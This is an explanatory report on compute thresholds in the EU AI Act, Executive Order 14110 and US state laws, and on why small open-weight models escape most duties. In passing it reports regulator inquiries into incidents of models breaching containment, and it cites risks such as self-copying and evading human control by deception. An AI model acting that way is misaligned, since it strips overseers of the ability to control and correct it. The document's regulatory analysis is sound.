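# Compute and cost thresholds in AI law and the exemption of small open models

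## What is training compute, and why do laws use it to sort AI models?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have used it to decide which models are subject to safety duties. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks) poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk to society, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and California, New York and Illinois have since written the same number into state law. Models below these thresholds are exempt from the strictest duties, and nearly all the small models that anyone can download are below them.

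Such a line, called a compute threshold, is an amount of training compute above which a law applies or a legal presumption begins. These thresholds are recent, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, identifies the executive order as the first working example.

### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, so "8B" in a model's name means eight billion parameters. During training, the model receives text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, known as the loss.

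Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication or addition. Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with this total. The Institute for Law & AI's article likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled, rather than its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a widely used training chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips, and more in practice, because chips seldom get near their top speed in training.

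A model is first trained on general text in a large run called pre-training. Any later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a score determines how the parameters change. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, although post-training as a whole could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because the rest was so small and partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The AI Act and the three state laws instead count cumulative compute, including post-training. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the state laws' definitions as materially identical. More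 recent evidence supports including post-training. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that post-training used about 20% of the compute budget of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

No compute threshold in American or European law counts inference, the computation a finished model uses to answer its users. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing thresholds and found that none of them addresses it.

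Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, tells developers to count the operations that generate private synthetic training data, but lets them leave out the compute used to train the stronger "parent" model. A small model can therefore benefit from a far larger training run while its own compute total stays low.

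An open-weight model is one whose parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. "Open source" is a narrower term in the AI Act because it also depends on the licence.

### Estimating training compute

A short formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute is approximately C ≈ 6ND, where C is measured in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, uses each active parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations in total. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many operations, or 4N, bringing the total to about 6N per token.

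Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about a fourteenth of the EU's systemic-risk line and less than a hundredth of the American one.

The word "active" is there because some models use only some of their parameters for each token. A dense model uses all of them, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Training a mixture-of-experts model that has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP for 15 trillion tokens, about a third of the European threshold.

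Erben and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a dense open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. The short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation that allows for the length of the training texts. An independent method uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Across 23 models with enough public information, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference matters less here than it would in most fields, because the thresholds are powers of ten. The Commission accepts either method and asks for an estimate accurate to within 30%.

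By the same formula, a model with 30 billion parameters would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and about 560 trillion to reach the American threshold of 10^26. The Commission's guidelines work through eight models of a few billion parameters or fewer, and the largest token count given for any of them is 36 trillion. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on that much text would use 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A model at the top of the small range could therefore just conceivably reach the European threshold, but it would not reach the American one on any ordinary training plan. The Institute for Law & AI's article also cites an estimate that developers will have used up the public stock of human writing between 2026 and 2032. They can repeat text or generate more, but few would have reason to do so on the scale of hundreds of trillions of tokens for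 a small model. In practice, a statute with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP leaves out small models even if it doesn't mention size.

### What "small" means, and how a law leaves a model out

People who argue about small models often mean different things by "small." The word usually means that a model has few parameters, roughly 30 billion or fewer, but it can also mean that the model was trained with little compute or that a small company made it.

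A model's parameter count, its training compute and the size of its developer often don't match. The Commission's examples include a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and another with only 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23. The smaller model used more compute because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. Only the smaller model is above 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose AI model. Llama 3.1 405B has a very large number of parameters and is well over the European compute threshold for systemic risk, but it is below the American threshold. Its developer, Meta, is a large company that has also published models with one and three billion parameters.

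A law can leave a model out by not mentioning it, by expressly exempting it, or by setting a monetary threshold. The first is the most common. The state laws place duties on developers of frontier models, which they define as foundation models (broadly trained models that developers can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations. These laws contain no frontier duties for smaller models, so their developers don't have to file a form or meet any condition to be left out.

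The AI Act expressly exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider qualifies only if it publishes the model's parameters and does not charge for the model, and it loses the exemption once the model counts as a systemic risk.

A monetary threshold can be based on the developer's revenue or on the cost of training. The state laws impose their heavier duties only on large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. A start-up with little revenue that used investors' money to train a model with 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer but not a large one. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead set a minimum training cost.

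A small open-weight model may benefit from more than one of these exemptions at once, so a reform that lowers a compute threshold could still leave it exempt under a revenue floor.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for compute thresholds. They wrote after the executive order and the AI Act had set their numbers, so they defend the choice but don't record how lawmakers made it.

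The main argument for sorting models by compute is that compute tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's loss, a measure of its error, falls as the compute used to train it increases. Models with a lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, though this improvement is uneven. According to the Institute for Law & AI's article, early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, could do almost no arithmetic, and the ability appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue goals their developers did not intend. People will also rely on them more widely, so any failure will have greater consequences.

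Compute can also be estimated before training begins. A developer who knows the planned size of the model and the amount of data can calculate 6 × N × D, and has good reason to do so when the run will cost millions. Capabilities can't be tested until there is a model to test. A law that requires precautions during training, such as protecting the parameters from theft, therefore needs a measure that is available by then.

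Outsiders can check the figure afterwards. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, so it can confirm a declared total without seeing the model's design or training data. Erben and colleagues, however, doubt that European regulators have clear legal authority to obtain such records, and they expect thorough verification to need new law or international agreements.

Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game. A developer can make a model do badly on one benchmark without making it less capable otherwise, but cutting compute while using the same methods makes the model worse. The qualification about methods is important because better methods get more out of each operation. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that describes four ways to reach frontier capability while staying under a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller existing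 model and spending more compute at inference.

Finally, training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental and excluding staff and earlier experiments. Universities and most start-ups do not spend that much on one model. But Heim and Koessler also cite a finding that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a fixed threshold will gradually reach developers with smaller budgets.

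In its guidelines, the Commission says it uses training compute because it isn't feasible to list all the capabilities that make a model general-purpose. Training compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data into a single figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission acknowledges that the figure is an imperfect proxy and leaves room to change its approach.

### A filter for further scrutiny

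Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should serve only as an initial filter, because compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Risk also depends on factors that can't be determined from the model itself, such as how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself. The threshold should identify models that need closer examination, and capability tests and risk assessments should then determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. Some precautions can apply from the start, provided that the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary.

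This reflects a trade-off between precision and ease of measurement. A crude measure should trigger duties that are provisional and cheap to meet, such as notifying a regulator, while expensive and lasting duties call for a better measure. Heim and Koessler point to similar filters elsewhere. In an ecological risk assessment, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site in depth only if it does. They also argue that most AI rules should not depend on compute. Discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a system, and copyright infringement can occur in training a model of any size.

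Filtering models by training compute also assumes that those below the threshold are mostly safe. Heim and Koessler think the great majority are highly unlikely to cause large-scale harm, but they accept that some could present significant risks, which they leave partly to other regulation. Exempting small open models is sound as long as the risky ones stay rare or other regulation deals with them.

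A year later, Erben and colleagues, with Heim again a co-author, proposed a narrower use for the filter. They advised against using a threshold to track a fixed level of capability over time, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach that level. They suggested using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any moment. On that reading, being below the threshold means only that other models are more advanced, and a model could stay below it while becoming as capable as those that worried lawmakers in 2023.

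The table gives the thresholds as of December 2026. The dates for New York and Illinois come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP or other operations) | Extra test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose AI model | 10^23 (Commission guidelines) | Generates text, speech, or images or video from text | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
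| EU AI Act: systemic risk | 10^25 | None; the Commission can also designate models below the line | As above |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None; separate line of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Training cost above $100 million; lower cost floor for fine-tuning | Vetoed September 2024 |
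| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |

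## What does the EU AI Act require of a small open model?

The AI Act requires little of most small open models. A developer whose model took less than about 10^23 FLOP to train usually has no duties under the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models. Between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, a developer who releases the model under a truly open licence must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A developer must test for large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft only if the model counts as a systemic risk, and an open licence then gives no exemption.

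Articles 51 to 55 of the Act contain these rules, and the European Commission explained how it interprets them in its July 2025 guidelines. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind developers, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The test for a general-purpose model

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model has no numerical threshold, so the European Commission set one in its guidelines. The Commission presumes a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. It based the figure on recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which refers to models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. The Commission estimated the training compute of widely used models of about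 that size and found that 10^23 FLOP was typical. It had proposed a different figure in its public consultation, but changed it after concluding that several of its reference models were unrepresentative. Academic groups and research non-profits had trained those models purely for research, using less than 10^23 FLOP.

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 6% of the 10^23 threshold. Its developer has no duties under this chapter, whatever the licence. The same model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. That is a lot for its size, but one of the Commission's examples has 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, for a total of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

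The compute figure is only indicative, and the Commission allows exceptions on both sides of it. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because it can do only one thing well. A model below 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks competently. Models like this should become more common as better training methods produce more capable models with the same compute. The Commission has said it may also consider benchmark results in future.

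The duties fall on the model's "provider", meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. When a developer uploads a model to a public repository, the provider is the developer, not the company that runs the repository. Giving a model away counts as placing it on the market if done in the course of a commercial activity, so a purely private release may fall outside the rules. The duties apply whether or not the developer is based in the EU. Developers who released a model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission does not expect them to retrain it if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden.

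### What the open-source exemption removes

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties, and Article 54 adds a fifth for providers outside the EU. Article 53(2) and a matching clause in Article 54 exempt providers of free and open-source models from three of these five duties, as the table shows. The AI Office, mentioned in the first row, is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

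| Duty | General-purpose model, closed or under a restrictive licence | General-purpose model, free and open-source | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU (non-EU providers) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
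| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure against attack | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission gives two reasons for the exemption, both from recital 102. Open models help research and the European economy, and a developer who publishes the parameters, the architecture and instructions for use already provides much of the transparency that the documentation is meant to ensure. But the parameters and architecture reveal little about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright, so the exemption doesn't cover the copyright policy or the training data summary. The policy must include a way to identify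 and respect rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. The summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template from the Commission.

The 8-billion-parameter model from the previous section, at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, is at about seven times the general-purpose threshold and well below the systemic-risk threshold. If its developer releases it under an open licence, this chapter of the Act requires only the copyright policy and the summary, neither of which concerns what a user could make the model do.

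If the licence is not open enough, the developer must also document the model's training and testing, including the results of any evaluation, and keep that record up to date. The developer still does not have to test the model for dangerous capabilities or reduce the risks it finds. The same rules apply to a company that keeps a model of the same size entirely closed. The open-source exemption therefore removes paperwork, while small models have no safety duties because they fall below the compute threshold. Repealing the exemption would give the AI Office more information about small open models but would not require anyone to make them safer.

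### Licences and business models that lose the exemption

To qualify for the exemption, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and the loss of any one of these rights ends the exemption. According to the European Commission, the following terms disqualify a licence:

- a limit to research or other non-commercial use;
- a ban on passing the model on;
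- a duty to obtain a further licence once a product has more than a set number of users;
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

A developer may require users to credit the original and to distribute modified versions under the same or similar terms. It may also check users' identities before they download the model, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

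The guidelines are less clear about safety restrictions. In one paragraph the Commission states that a licence should not restrict use beyond requiring attribution and similar distribution terms. A few paragraphs later it accepts specific safety terms that forbid uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and based on objective criteria. A developer who bans using its model for weapons work can probably rely on the later paragraph, but a long list of forbidden uses is riskier.

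Charging money also ends the exemption, and the Commission interprets this broadly. A model does not qualify if it is free for academics but not for companies, if it works only with paid support, or if it is available only on the developer's own website and users must pay or are shown advertisements. Requiring users to hand over personal data also counts, unless the developer processes the data strictly for the model's security and makes no commercial gain from it. A company can still give the model away and sell optional support, extra tools or a premium version. Transactions between microenterprises do not count as monetisation.

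Finally, the developer must publish the model's parameters, architecture and information on use. The information on use must cover at least the kinds of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a product. So an exempt developer still has to write some documentation, but for the public and as a condition of the exemption.

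These conditions can give cautious developers more work. A university spin-off that releases a small model for research only, perhaps because it worries about misuse, must meet all the documentation duties, but a competitor that releases the same model without restricting its use does not have to meet them all.

### Open models above 10^25 FLOP

An open model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Article 51(2) presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model therefore counts as a systemic-risk model.

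The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run starts, so the notice may be due before the model exists. The notice should give the estimate to two significant figures and describe the estimation method. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute, including any training after release, because the Commission treats everything the same developer does to a model after pre-training begins as part of one life cycle.

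At this point, the developer loses all the exemptions for open models and must meet the duties of Article 55. The risks it must assess and mitigate include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Some of these duties fit open models badly. The Commission expects developers to assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's life. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, add a filter or withdraw it, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't control copies that people have already downloaded. Cybersecurity matters mainly before release, because the weights are public afterwards. In practice, most of the burden on the developer of an open model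 falls before release, when it can still decide not to publish the weights.

### What counts towards the total

The European Commission counts compute differently for its two tests, which matters for small models. For the 10^23 test, a developer counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 test, the developer counts cumulative compute, which in principle means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities before and after release.

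Cumulative compute includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that the developer keeps private. Discarded data also counts, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. A developer that starts from existing parameters or merges several models adds the compute used to produce each of them. It can leave out the compute used for evaluations, failed experiments, generating publicly accessible synthetic data, and training the parent model in distillation or auxiliary models such as reward models (which score answers during reinforcement learning).

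To see how far this last rule reaches, suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens generated by a teacher model. The teacher has 400 billion parameters and took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP | Counts towards 10^23? | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the small model | 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 | 4.8 × 10^22 | Yes | Yes |
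| Generating the data | 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 | 8 × 10^23 | No | Yes, if the data is private |
| Training the teacher | Given | 4 × 10^25 | No | No |

Generating text takes only the forward pass, so its compute is calculated with a factor of 2 instead of the 6 used for training. The small model's cumulative compute is about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP, most of it from generating text with the teacher, which is less than a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold. On the narrower count, the model has 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP and also falls below the general-purpose threshold, even though everything it learned came from a model at four times the systemic-risk threshold.

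Heavy filtering could bring the small model's total close to 10^25 FLOP. If the developer kept only one token in ten, the teacher would have to generate 10 trillion tokens, using 8 × 10^24 FLOP. But the developer could then publish the synthetic data and exclude the compute used to generate it.

### Modifying someone else's model

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and publish the result, so the European Commission had to decide when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. In principle, they do when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

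For the model trained with 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a third is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Since the model has 8 billion parameters, that equals training it on another 5 trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute, about 1% of the pre-training amount according to Heim and Koessler. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present and calls the rule mainly forward-looking.

If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10^24 for one with systemic risk. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the lower figure is equivalent to training on about 700 billion tokens. A developer who keeps its training compute secret can therefore make it harder for others to build on its work.

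A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the new data. The modifier can use the open-source exemption if it meets the usual conditions. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified version is one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the duties of Article 55.

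The Commission chose a relative test so that it would treat large and small models alike, since training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. But compute is a poor measure of what a modification does. A short fine-tuning run on a narrow set of dangerous material could change a model's risk far more than training on 5 trillion tokens of ordinary web text. The Commission could still invoke its general principle in such a case, but a modifier who looks only at the compute threshold will conclude that it has no duties.

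The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. If a company takes an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of its own, the cumulative total is 1.1 × 10^25. But the company is not a provider under the indicative test, because it added only 22% of the original compute. The original developer's model is still below the threshold, so nobody has to notify the Commission.

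### Rebutting the presumption

The Act presumes that a model above the 10^25 threshold poses systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Under Article 52(2), the developer submits its arguments with its notification. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the developer and looks for evidence that the model does not match the most advanced models, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, its architecture and its training data. It also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold. The developer cannot rely on safeguards because, in the Commission's view, a model that is safe only because of them still poses the risk, which the developer must keep managing.

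Filing the arguments does not suspend the duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the developer has been subject to Article 55 since the model crossed the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end when the developer learns of the decision, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission treats "the most advanced models" as a changing standard, which it expects to rise as models improve. That should help open developers with models slightly over 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been among the most advanced when legislators wrote the Act, but in late 2026 its developer could plausibly show that it is well behind them.

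### Designating a model below the line

Article 51(1)(b) allows the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The developer's duties start when it learns of the decision, and any open-source exemption ends. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new and objective reasons.

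This is the only part of the chapter that could impose safety duties on a small open model, but it is hard to apply because it uses the same moving standard that helps developers rebut the presumption. A small model that only matches the best models of 2024 does not have capabilities equivalent to the most advanced models of 2026. The Act also defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model that is mediocre at most tasks but unusually helpful for building a weapon would be a difficult case.

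Annex XIII sets out the criteria for a designation. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists several, including the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the training compute and the kinds of input and output. A small model will score low on at least the first. The annex also covers benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. It presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. That measure suits a paid online service better than an open model, because people who download a model from a repository and run it on their own machines are not registered with its developer. A very popular open model might therefore have few registered users or none.

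The better arguments for designating a small open model would therefore come from evaluations or evidence of its actual impact. The Commission must weigh the criteria as a whole, and a low parameter count does not rule out designation.

The Commission's own announcements give no sign that it has yet designated a model below the threshold. Its August 2026 statement on enforcement mentions no such decision, and neither does its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, which describes the panel's work so far. The Commission has had the power to designate such models since August 2025, but it appointed the panel's members only in June 2026, so designation through a qualified alert has been possible for about half a year.

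### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year after they took effect. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information (Article 91), evaluate models itself (Article 92), require a developer to reduce risks or recall a model (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for any company with a turnover below €500 million is therefore €15 million, which could be many times a small developer's revenue. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that refusing a request for information is enough for a fine.

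Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission can ask for any access that a developer's own staff have in order to evaluate a model, including access to the source code, the parameters and the infrastructure the model runs on. It can also have the developer switch off logs that would record the evaluation. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures based on preliminary evidence of an infringement, before it opens formal proceedings. A developer facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

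The AI Office can download an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone, which makes open models the easiest to examine. A recall would stop the developer from distributing the model but would not delete the copies on other people's computers. Enforcement against open models therefore works best if the Commission acts before release, but developers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP don't have to tell it that a release is coming.

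The AI Office also has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and 40 people work on AI safety across the whole office (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). So far they have concentrated on the largest developers. The European Commission reports that the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which models breached containment, and that the scientific panel contributed questions. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can file complaints against its provider, and employees can report violations confidentially, so either might bring a smaller developer to the office's attention.

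### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. Its best-known change postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. None of its 43 points amends Articles 51 to 55, Annex XIII, or the powers to evaluate models, order measures and fine providers of general-purpose models. Both compute thresholds and the open-source exemption are unchanged, and the Commission keeps its power to amend the 10^25 threshold.

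Three amendments outside the Act's chapter on general-purpose models still affect small open models. One makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. If a start-up releases a small general-purpose model and runs its own chatbot on it, the AI Office will usually supervise both.

The second amendment changes Article 25(4), which requires companies that build high-risk systems to agree in writing with their suppliers on the information and technical access the companies need to comply with the Act. The amendment added suppliers of AI models to this rule and made breaches subject to fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose AI models. From December 2027, when the first high-risk rules apply, the developer of a small open model could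 have to enter into such an agreement. It is unclear how this would work when a company downloads a model without contacting its developer.

The third is a new prohibition, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It applies to systems made for that purpose and to systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The prohibition has no compute threshold, so it can apply to an image generator built on a model of any size.

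## What did Executive Order 14110 require developers to report?

Executive Order 14110 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, their protection of the model's parameters and the results of their safety tests. It did not require them to run tests or adopt safeguards. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, and at least two models crossed it. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, when no known model had reached 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

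### The reports

Section 4.2 of the order, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or showed an intent to, had to keep the government informed about:

- their current and planned training runs, including how they protected them from physical and cyber attack;
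- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, and what the company had done to improve them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and the model's ability to copy itself.

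A company that had run no tests could say so in its report. But Heim and Koessler expected the reporting requirement to push companies to test and to improve their security, because an empty report would look irresponsible.

| What triggered a report | Threshold | What the owner or developer reported |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Training plans, parameters, test results |
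| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | The same |
| A computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second at top speed, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | Existence, location and total computing power |

The cluster threshold is a computing speed, while the other two are total numbers of operations. A cluster exactly at the threshold would need about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. It would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at top speed, but in practice it would need a month or more. Anyone with such a cluster, including individuals, had to report it, whether or not they had trained a model on it. This gave the government a second way to find out who could train a model using more than 10^26 operations.

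The order also directed the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a model with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of this size.

### The Defense Production Act

A president needs a statute to impose duties on private companies, and Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require the reports. The Act lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can supply the national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that collected the reports, argued in the Federal Register (2024) that military suppliers would come to depend on advanced models. It said the government therefore had to know whether enough companies were building them, whether the models were reliable and well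 protected, and what an enemy could do with them.

This power let the Bureau obtain information but not order a company to change or withhold a model, however bad the test results were. The Act also made the reports confidential, so outside researchers could not learn from them.

The Bureau sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline.

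### How 10^26 compared with the models of 2023

The order's main threshold, 10^26 operations, was higher than the compute used to train any model then in use. Heim and Koessler found that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported training a model with that much compute. Only a few models had passed 10^25 operations. Inflection-2's developer had confirmed that it was one of them, and others were included based on outside estimates, among them OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

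The compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that had just reached 10^25 operations would reach 10^26 in about 20 months, so the order was written for models that companies would train in 2024 and 2025.

Heim and Koessler see a case for a threshold as high as 10^26, because models larger than any before them may have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted. They add that a regulator who chooses 10^26 should believe that no existing model is dangerous, even after the best available post-training. The European threshold of 10^25 is more cautious because it also covers the most advanced existing models. Policymakers did not look closely at small models when setting either threshold.

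The 10^26 threshold and the order's other figures were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting. The Secretary was to do this after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update the conditions regularly.

### "At least tens of billions of parameters"

The order also wrote size into its definitions. Under section 3(k), a dual-use foundation model had to meet all of these conditions:

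- its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels);
- it contained at least tens of billions of parameters;
- it was useful in a wide range of contexts;
- it performed well, or someone could easily modify it to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

The definition gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model with these capabilities met the definition even if it had safeguards to stop people from using them.

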